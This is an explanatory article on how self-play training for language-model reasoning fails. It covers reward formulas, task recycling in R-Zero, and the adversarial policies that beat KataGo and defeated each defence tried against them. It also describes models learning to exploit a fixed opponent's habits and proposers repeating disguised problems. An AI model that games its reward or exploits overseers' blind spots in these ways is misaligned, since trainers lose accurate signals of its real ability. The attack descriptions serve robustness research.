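# Failure modes of self-play training for language model reasoning

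## What is self-play for language model reasoning, and how does one round work?

In self-play, a model trains with tasks, opponents or critics that come from the model itself or from copies of it. The method became well known through board games. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In 2025 several research groups applied the idea to reasoning in large language models. A model writes mathematics or programming problems, attempts them, and learns from the results.

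Training a language model to reason usually requires many questions with known answers, which people have to write and check. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) argues that this effort may soon become unsustainable, and that tasks written by humans may have little to teach a system that has surpassed human ability. Self-play would avoid both limits because the model sets its own problems, provided that the problems are sound and there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

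### Learning from sampled answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs that received a high reward become more likely. A language model's output is a worked answer, generated one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On reasoning tasks, the reward usually comes from an automatic check of the final result, which compares a mathematical answer with a stored one or runs tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is typically 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

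The most common rule for turning these marks into a change in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The model answers the same problem several times, the checker marks each attempt, and GRPO gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

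Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each step and penalise drift from an earlier version of the model.

If the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then contribute nothing to the gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, and only the penalty on drift still acts. GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone, so this happens whenever all the rewards in a group are equal,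 whether or not the answers are correct.

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a group's update is a direction pointing from the wrong attempts towards the correct ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k correct attempts out of G, that multiplier is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. It is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all the attempts are correct or all are wrong, so a unanimous group produces no update. A problem that the model solves with probability p produces a unanimous group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this almost never happens for a problem the model solves half the time, but it happens about two times in three for a problem with a 5 per cent success rate. Using the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math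 dataset, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

One remedy is to discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025) describes a modified version of GRPO that keeps sampling problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that the computation spent on the discarded problems is wasted. The waste grows as the model improves and a fixed set of problems becomes too easy. In the *DAPO* experiments, the number of problems that the model always solved kept rising during training. Self-play offers a way around this, because a model that writes problems can learn to write ones that the current solver gets right only some of the time.

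Researchers also track policy entropy during self-play training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) defines it as the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens it generates. A low value means the model produces a narrow range of outputs.

### Three forms of self-play

The form that dominates work on reasoning has two roles. A proposer writes tasks and a solver answers them. The share of the solver's sampled answers to one task that the checker marks correct is the pass rate, and the proposer's reward depends on it. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, reduce a round to five steps, for the case where the tasks are programs:

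1. The proposer writes a task.
2. An outside environment runs it and returns the true answer.
3. A filter, the data gate, decides whether the task enters the training pool.
4. The solver answers tasks from the pool.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and training updates them.

Two steps in this loop, the gate and the reward, can check the models' outputs against something outside the models. The gate may reject a program that crashes. A grounded reward compares an answer with an external result, such as a program's real output or a proof checker's verdict. An intrinsic reward uses only the models' own outputs, such as how many sampled answers agree. Some systems have no outside environment, so neither step provides an external check.

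Papers use different names for the roles. Absolute Zero has a proposer and a solver, while R-Zero, the other system described below, has a "challenger" and a solver. *Agent0* (2025), which extends the loop to models that use software tools, has a "curriculum agent" and an "executor agent". The executor agent is the solver, but in work on Absolute Zero, "executor" refers to the Python interpreter that runs the programs.

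Two-player language games are closer to the self-play used by Go programs. Two copies of a model compete through text, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A short program can apply the rules to determine who won, without relying on any model's opinion. However, the result doesn't show whether the winner reasoned well or whether the skill transfers to other tasks. There is some evidence that it can transfer. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes SPIRAL, a 2025 system that trains on zero-sum games, as a point of comparison. The small open model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks after SPIRAL training, compared with 42.6 before it.

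In debate, two copies of a model argue for competing answers before a judge, which may be a person or another model, and the side that persuades the judge gets the reward. The only check against outside facts is what the judge already knows or can verify during the argument, so if the judge can be persuaded of a false conclusion, nothing else in the procedure will correct it. *J-Zero* (2026) also uses a judge, but it is related to the proposer–solver loop rather than a form of debate, because it trains the judge together with a proposer and a solver.

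### One round of Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero builds each task from a small Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. There are three kinds of exercise, depending on which part is hidden. In deduction the solver predicts the output, in abduction it finds an input that produces a given output, and in induction it writes a program that fits a set of input-output examples. A single model both proposes and solves the tasks, under different prompts.

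Before training starts, the model generates and stores a set of tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave it one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, but say the model could have started without it. A round then runs as follows.

1. *Proposing.* For deduction and abduction, the training program draws a few earlier tasks from the store, shows them to the model, and asks for something different. The model writes a program and an input. For induction, it receives an existing program and writes a set of new inputs together with a short description of what the program does.
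2. *Checking the task.* Python runs the program. The task passes if the program finishes without an error and returns something, uses none of a list of forbidden packages, and gives the same output on two separate runs. That output becomes the answer key. A valid task goes into the store.
3. *Solving.* The model, now as solver, sees the task with one part missing. In induction it sees half of the examples and the description.
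4. *Checking the answer.* For deduction, Python compares the predicted output with the real one. For abduction it runs the program on the solver's input and looks at what comes out, since several inputs may lead to the same output. For induction the solver's program must also reproduce the examples it did not see, which discourages it from simply listing the known cases.
5. *Updating.* Both roles receive their rewards, and one joint update changes the model.

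The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer in the proper format costs 0.5, and a badly formatted one costs 1. To set the proposer's reward, the solver attempts the new task several times, which gives an estimate of the pass rate:

proposer's reward = 0, if the pass rate is 0 or 1
proposer's reward = 1 − pass rate, otherwise

A task receives no reward if the solver always gets it right or never does. Otherwise, harder tasks receive more reward. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right only once.

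Two details of Absolute Zero's design affect how it can fail. First, it compares each reward with the average across tasks of the same type for the same role, six averages in all, whereas GRPO compares attempts at a single task. A task on which every attempt gets the same result can therefore still produce a gradient for the solver, which it would not under GRPO. The proposer's reward discourages such tasks by giving them zero. Second, Absolute Zero stores every valid task, even if it earned the proposer no reward. Its data gate therefore tests whether a program runs and gives a stable output, but not whether the solver can learn anything from the task.

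In this loop, Python runs each program to get the correct answer and also marks the solver's answers, so the model never supplies the ground truth. But this requires every task to be a program that an interpreter can run.

### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to remove that restriction. Its proposer writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, so an interpreter cannot supply the answers. The method starts with two copies of one base model and trains them separately, in turns.

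In the opening phase the solver stays fixed while the proposer learns. The prompt asks for a new competition-style problem, hard enough that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve it. The solver answers each problem ten times. Whichever final answer appears most often becomes the pseudo-label, an answer key that the models have made themselves with no outside check. (The prompt also tells the proposer to state the answer to its own problem, but the published algorithm takes the key from the vote.) The training program then computes p, the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, and rewards the proposer with

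proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This reward is highest, at 1, when exactly half of the answers match the most common one (the pseudo-label), and it falls linearly to 0 when all of them do. It also falls when fewer than half match, but it cannot reach 0 because at least one answer always matches the pseudo-label. For example, if a problem gets ten different answers, p = 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

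With that reward alone, the proposer could write one good problem over and over. R-Zero therefore subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the problems in a batch by overlap in wording and penalizes each problem by its group's share of the batch, so a problem in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. The total reward never drops below zero, and a response in the wrong format earns zero. After five updates, the proposer writes the next training set.

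R-Zero's challenger writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. R-Zero keeps a problem only if three to seven of the ten answers match that label. Huang and colleagues use this data gate to remove problems that are too easy or too hard. It also removes some bad problems, because widely scattered answers often point to an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. Absolute Zero's gate checks whether a task is valid and ignores its difficulty, whereas R-Zero's gate measures agreement and uses it as an indirect sign of validity.

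The proposer now stays fixed while the solver trains on the surviving problems for fifteen GRPO updates. The solver samples five answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the stored pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The cycle then repeats with the improved solver. The main results come from three cycles.

During training, nothing outside the two models is used to check whether an answer is right. The method relies on what the base model learned before self-play and on the assumption that separate attempts will agree on the correct answer more often than on any particular mistake. That assumption does not always hold. Researchers use outside answer keys only after training, when they test the solver on standard benchmarks.

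### The two rewards compared

The table compares the formulas when the solver attempts a task eight times and the checker, either Python or the majority vote, marks two, four or all eight answers correct. The R-Zero figures leave out the repetition penalty, and the last column gives Bay and Yearick's multiplier for the solver's update under GRPO.

| Answers marked correct | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's proposer | Size of a GRPO update |
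|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 0 | 0 |

Of the tasks in the first two rows, Absolute Zero rewards its proposer more for the one that the solver usually fails, while R-Zero rewards its proposer more for the one on which the solver is evenly split.

"Marked correct" also means something different in the two columns. In Absolute Zero it means that Python confirmed the answer, while in R-Zero it means that the answer matched the most common one, although Huang and colleagues call the share of matching answers the solver's "accuracy". Suppose two of eight answers to a problem are right and the other six all give the same wrong number. With a Python check, the pass rate would be 2 in 8, and Absolute Zero's proposer would earn 0.75. With majority vote, the wrong number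 would become the answer key, 6 of the 8 answers would match it, and R-Zero's proposer would earn 0.50.

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for aiming at one half. Earlier work showed that the distance between the current solver and an ideal one, a measure of how much is left to learn from a task, is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. The argument is only suggestive, because a lower bound that peaks at one half does not show that learning itself peaks there. Bay and Yearick's result suggests that GRPO's update is also largest at one half, but the peak is gentle. Moving from four correct answers to two shrinks the update by about 13 per cent, while R-Zero's reward to the proposer drops by half.

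Chae and colleagues replaced the proposer's reward in the Absolute Zero code with one that peaks at a 50 per cent pass rate, and final validation accuracy was 2 per cent lower than with the original. They tested only models of 3 and 7 billion parameters within one framework, so their experiments do not establish which reward is better in general. The result is still evidence against the idea that the shape of the proposer's reward explains R-Zero's success, which Chae and colleagues attribute to other parts of that system.

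### The gains that drew attention

Interest in these methods comes from results the two papers reported in 2025. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming, only on Python exercises it generated itself. Its average on mathematics benchmarks still rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more, with an overall improvement of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and over 13 at 14 billion.

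Huang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning, without any outside check on the training answers. Much of the improvement depended on training the proposer. When the solver learned from problems written by an untrained proposer, its mathematics average was 45.0, compared with 49.9 for the full method. The gains came within three cycles and faded with longer training.

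Others soon took up the loop, among them *Agent0* with its tool-using models and *LongZero* (2026), which applies self-play to reasoning over long texts.

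## How did self-play fail in games?

Researchers understand the failures of self-play best in games, where the rules determine who won and anyone can train a new opponent to look for weaknesses. Training can cycle, with each version beating the last but no overall improvement. A program that beats all its earlier versions can also lose most of its games to an opponent it never met in training. Experiments on the Go program KataGo showed that the second failure can occur without the first.

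### Rock-paper-scissors

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the player who chooses the row receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A strategy may be a single choice or a random mix of choices. A best response to a strategy is any strategy that earns the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by switching alone. In the only equilibrium here, both players choose each option a third of the time. The average payoff at equilibrium is the value of the game. It is 0 here, as in every zero-sum game that treats the two players alike.

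The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which a best-responding opponent's payoff exceeds the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, which has a value of 0, always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because an opponent who chooses paper wins every time. Choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every reply wins, loses and ties equally often. Choosing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper earns 0.50 − 0.25 against it. All three strategies average 0 against a copy of themselves, so their self-play scores are the same even though their exploitability differs.

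In the simplest form of self-play, each new agent is a best response to the previous one. If the first agent plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every agent always beats its predecessor but has an exploitability of 1.

Picking at random from all the past agents works much better. After ten agents, rock has appeared four times and paper and scissors three times each, so a player who picks this way has an exploitability of only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This figure shrinks towards zero as the history grows, because a fixed reply's expected score against this player equals its average score against all the past agents. Paper wins while the agents play rock but loses once they play scissors, so no fixed reply keeps winning for long.

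In game theory, regret is the amount by which the best fixed choice in hindsight would have outscored actual play. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) analyses the case in which both players start alike and update by the same algorithm. Their expected payoff is then zero in every round, so regret per round equals the exploitability of the average strategy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, average play converges to an equilibrium even while current play keeps cycling.

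Averaging the strategies in a cycle does not always give the equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, rock's win over scissors counts double. Best responses still cycle through the three options in the same order, so the average strategy still plays each a third of the time. But the equilibrium is now a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, and always playing rock earns a third of a point per round against the average strategy. Fictitious play, which responds to the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one, does converge in zero-sum games. Ordinary self-play with a neural network has a further problem, because it produces the latest network rather than an average of all past networks.

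### Skill and cycles

Most games mix the circularity of rock-paper-scissors with ordinary differences in skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the payoffs of any such game split into these two parts. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's payoff against agent w, for example its probability of winning minus one half. Then

f(v) = average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w

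φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + remainder

The bracketed term is the transitive part, in which a single rating per agent predicts every result. The remainder is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for each agent, so an advantage over some opponents comes with a disadvantage against others.

Suppose agent A beats B in 90 per cent of games, B beats C in 90 per cent, and C beats A in 60 per cent. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each agent's rating is its average margin against all three agents, counting a tie against itself, so A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1. The difference between their ratings predicts that A beats C by 0.2, but A loses by 0.1, leaving a remainder of −0.3. The remainders for A against B and B against C are both 0.3. Self-play that currently holds A would accept C as an improvement, replacing the highest-rated agent with the lowest-rated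 one.

Self-play therefore relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. This holds in games where skill dominates, and self-play works well there because the opponent improves along with the learner. A fixed weak opponent stops being useful once the learner wins nearly every game. The assumption fails in games dominated by cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas. The final self-play agent did worse than what three other methods produced by training against a set of past agents.

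The ratings also depend on which opponents go into the average. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it is always possible that an agent that looks inferior belongs to a cycle whose other members have not yet appeared.

How much this matters in practice depends on how large the cyclic part is in games that people play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that it is largest at middling skill. If height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, such a game is shaped like a spinning top. It is wide in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre, and narrow at the ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

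Czarnecki and colleagues proved part of this by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player uses its first stones, placed on its own half of the board, to signal which strategy it is following. The two players then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table, which can encode a cycle. Because nobody would play Go this way, Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top.

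The evidence for the narrowing at high skill comes from experiments with nine games. For eight board games, including Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, the experiments used about 1,000 agents per game, sampled from standard search programs at different strengths, some of which tried to lose. For the video game StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program that learned by playing against a large set of its own variants. All nine samples had the predicted shape. Simulated training that kept only a few past opponents cycled in all nine games.

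If the hypothesis is right, cycles should hinder self-play early in training and fade as the program gets stronger. But the board-game samples contained only general-purpose players, and none was found by searching for the opponent that a particular strong agent handles worst.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. More search, measured in visits per move, makes it stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

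An adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network on any position but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access. KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. The adversary played a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself, learning only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and faced early versions of KataGo first, then the latest one, and finally versions with more search.

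The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, a setting at which it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed as well, which ended the game. The attack used 0.13 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. After a simple patch forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

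Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different, more damaging exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the unpatched version lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at that setting. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attack is called cyclic after the ring of stones, not after cycling in training. It took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

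The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary occasionally beat two other strong programs it had never trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

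An adversary's results give a lower bound on exploitability, because a true best response would do at least as well. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and both players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. An adversary that wins 97.3 per cent of its games then averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 per game, so its opponent's exploitability is at least about 0.95. On the same scale, always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time.

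Before the attack, it was reasonable to expect a much lower figure because, as Wang and colleagues observe, self-play tends to find easy exploits and train them away. But exploitability is an agent's worst loss against any possible opponent, and self-play tests the agent only against opponents that its own training produces. Good results against those opponents therefore put no upper limit on how badly the agent can lose to a new one.

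Wang and colleagues also see a conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis, which implies that comparisons among very strong programs are mostly transitive. In the strict version of the hypothesis, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so the cycle would put KataGo in the same layer as the amateurs. The looser version that Czarnecki and colleagues apply to real games compares whole groups of strategies. It is consistent with the attack because it allows a single strong program like KataGo to lose to a particular weak one.

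### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began winning again.

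*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two more defences. The first was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

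| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
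| Nine-round arms race | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences can't be ranked from these rows, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders different amounts of search. Every defence stopped, or nearly stopped, the attack it had trained on, but lost to an adversary that trained against it afterwards. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring, with a differently shaped group of stones inside it. Humans find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

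The arms race shows that exploitability can persist without cycling. Each new KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, and each new adversary beat all earlier KataGos, so the run passed the usual test of progress in self-play and neither side returned to strategies that had already failed. But a new adversary, trained without playing the intermediate versions and with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation, won 81 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits.

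Some earlier versions had looked safe because the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against them, but the last adversary beat those same versions even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that their targets were no more robust than the final version, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

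The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary's win rate was 81 per cent when KataGo used 512 visits, but levelled off at 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used eighteen times as much computation as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually secure a Go program if someone finds a way to generate them with less computation, though nobody had shown this when they wrote.

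Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually fragile, but similar results exist elsewhere. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports tests of self-play agents in small poker games and other settings, against an adversary that removes some of the agent's available actions. Targeted removal did 2.2 times as much harm as random removal in a poker game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531, and further training did not restore the agents' play. This adversary changes the game instead of playing within its rules, so the weakness is of a different kind from KataGo's. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that looks for flaws using less computation. It searches for game situations an agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

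### Why self-play missed the weakness

In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, initially suggested that a convolutional network learns a simple local method of counting a group's liberties, the empty points that keep it alive. This method works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases but fails on rings, and he suspected that self-play produces too few rings to correct it. The vision transformer has no convolutions but failed in the same way, which counts against convolutions being part of the cause.

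Tseng and colleagues use a process of elimination to name self-play, which generates the training data, as a likely remaining cause. They argue that a single opponent of equal strength and identical reasoning may discourage exploration, but they do not rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. They also did not test the same network with another training method, such as AlphaStar's or policy-space response oracles, which train against a maintained set of strategies.

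Wu later gave a more specific explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments. There are an enormous number of ways for large groups of stones to fight. Self-play explores the ordinary fights reasonably well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over to rings. This leaves many gaps. An adversary needs only one of them, and training the network on that gap leaves the others open.

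The "gift" attack has a different origin. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevents it from recapturing. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but the rule almost never affects the outcome there. Wu found that changing the rule didn't change the network's predictions in these positions. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the many games in which the shape was harmless.

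## Do language models in self-play cycle or become exploitable?

Language models trained by self-play could cycle in two ways. In a game played through text, the model's strategy could rotate as in rock-paper-scissors. In the proposer–solver loop, the proposer could keep returning to kinds of problem that the solver has already practised. Several groups have documented proposers repeating problems. There is much less evidence about whether strategies rotate, mainly because researchers have rarely run the tests that would show it.

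### Strategies in language games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. A single model played both sides under different prompts and wrote out its reasoning before each move. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks had risen from 34.0 to 44.5.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents to test whether an improving opponent mattered. Training against a random player collapsed. Against a fixed language model, the learner improved at first and then levelled off. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, rose from 0 per cent at step 16 to 62.5 per cent at step 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than under self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner had learned to exploit that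 opponent's habits. The win rate alone would not show this, since a model that was getting better at the game in general would also win more often.

In self-play, they matched the model against its own version from 16 steps earlier. The newer version won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16, 51.7 per cent at step 128 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. They read this as a sign that the opponent stayed challenging. However, a win rate just above 50 per cent could come from a model that is slowly improving, has stopped improving, or is slowly cycling through strategies. Games against much older versions would help distinguish these cases.

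A fixed test opponent can also hide large differences. Liu and colleagues trained three specialists, one on each game, and tested them on Pig Dice, a dice game that none of them had practised:

| Specialist trained on | Win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Win rate against the other two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 97.6% | 56.7% |
| Kuhn poker | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Negotiation | 98.6% | 1.1% |

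The specialists look equally good against Gemini, but when they play each other, the negotiation specialist loses nearly every game to the other two. Because it loses to both, the three models do not form a cycle.

In the most severe failure in these experiments, models stopped writing out their reasoning. SPIRAL normally compares each result with a running average for that role in that game. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. The average over both roles is zero, so without separate averages, training on balance reinforces whatever the first player wrote and discourages whatever the second player wrote, however well each played. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 steps. The model gave bare answers such as "bet", and its general reasoning score fell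 from 44 to 40 per cent. With the averages in place, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Liu and colleagues blame the collapse on noisy gradients. The reward depends only on who wins, so it also did nothing to prevent the collapse.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a game in which cycling would be easier to see. A seeker and a hider each choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. At equilibrium, both players choose at random and average zero, as in rock-paper-scissors.

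In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained in three stages against frozen copies of its previous version. It was rewarded for predicting the opponent's move and replying correctly. When the model played both roles against itself in 50-round matches, the seeker won by an average of 6.8 points before this training and 17 points after it.

Like the attacks on KataGo, this result sets a lower bound on exploitability. For the hider, that bound is 17 ÷ 50, or 0.34 per round, where 1 is the worst possible. The same calculation before training gives 0.14. Averaging the score over both roles would hide this problem, because the average is always zero when a model plays itself.

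In a separate run by Xie and colleagues, the model's relative strength as seeker and hider varied widely between checkpoints. After 100, 300 and 600 updates, the model playing seeker beat itself playing hider by 11.1, 18.3 and 2.9 points. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger model, its losing margin as seeker shrank from 14.1 to 8.6 points, while its losing margin as hider grew from 7.3 to 17.5. The model was trained on stored matches against simple opponents, not through self-play, though cycling could produce similar swings. Each figure comes from 20 matches and a single training run, and none shows whether a later checkpoint would lose to an earlier one.

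### Do styles of argument form a cycle?

In debate, strategies can cycle only if no style of argument beats all the others. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Debate to Deceive*, measured the payoffs between three styles: logic, appeals to emotion and appeals to credible sources. Two models argued opposite sides of a factual claim, each keeping to one style throughout. A third model read the claim and a passage from one side, then gave a verdict. The researchers ran nine pairings of styles on 50 claims, for a total of 450 debates. They split the payoffs into transitive and cyclic parts, using Balduzzi and colleagues' method, and attributed 87 per cent of the variation to the cyclic part.

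That 87 per cent is a share of very small differences between the styles. They differed by at most 2 percentage points against each other, and with 50 debates per pairing, a single changed verdict moves a success rate by 2 points. Even if all three styles were equally good, random errors of similar size in each comparison would produce a cyclic share at least this large about one time in fifteen. The measurement is compatible with a cycle among these styles, but one too weak to matter much in training.

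### Recycled tasks

In proposer–solver training, repetition is easier to demonstrate. R-Diverse, by Li and colleagues, compared R-Zero's problems by how they are solved rather than how they are worded, and found that new problems increasingly resembled both those from earlier rounds and others in the same round. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell over the same period, which would normally suggest growing variety.

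They call this mismatch a diversity illusion and distinguish two forms. The local diversity illusion arises because the penalty covers one batch at a time, so it doesn't apply when the proposer repeats a problem from an earlier round. The surface diversity illusion arises because the penalty is based only on wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even when the same equations solve both.

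GPT-4o judged whether each new problem was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent. The solver also eventually became less accurate. With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's mathematics average reached 49.1 after three rounds but dropped to 42.9 after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6. The 8-billion-parameter version fell less, from 54.7 to a final 53.1.

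R-Diverse changes the loop in two main ways. To look past wording, it asks a coding model to turn each problem into a short Python function with generic variable names. A second model converts the function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two problems count as similar if their embeddings point in similar directions. R-Diverse also keeps the embeddings of problems that passed the data gate in earlier rounds and penalises the proposer for coming too close to them:

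memory penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

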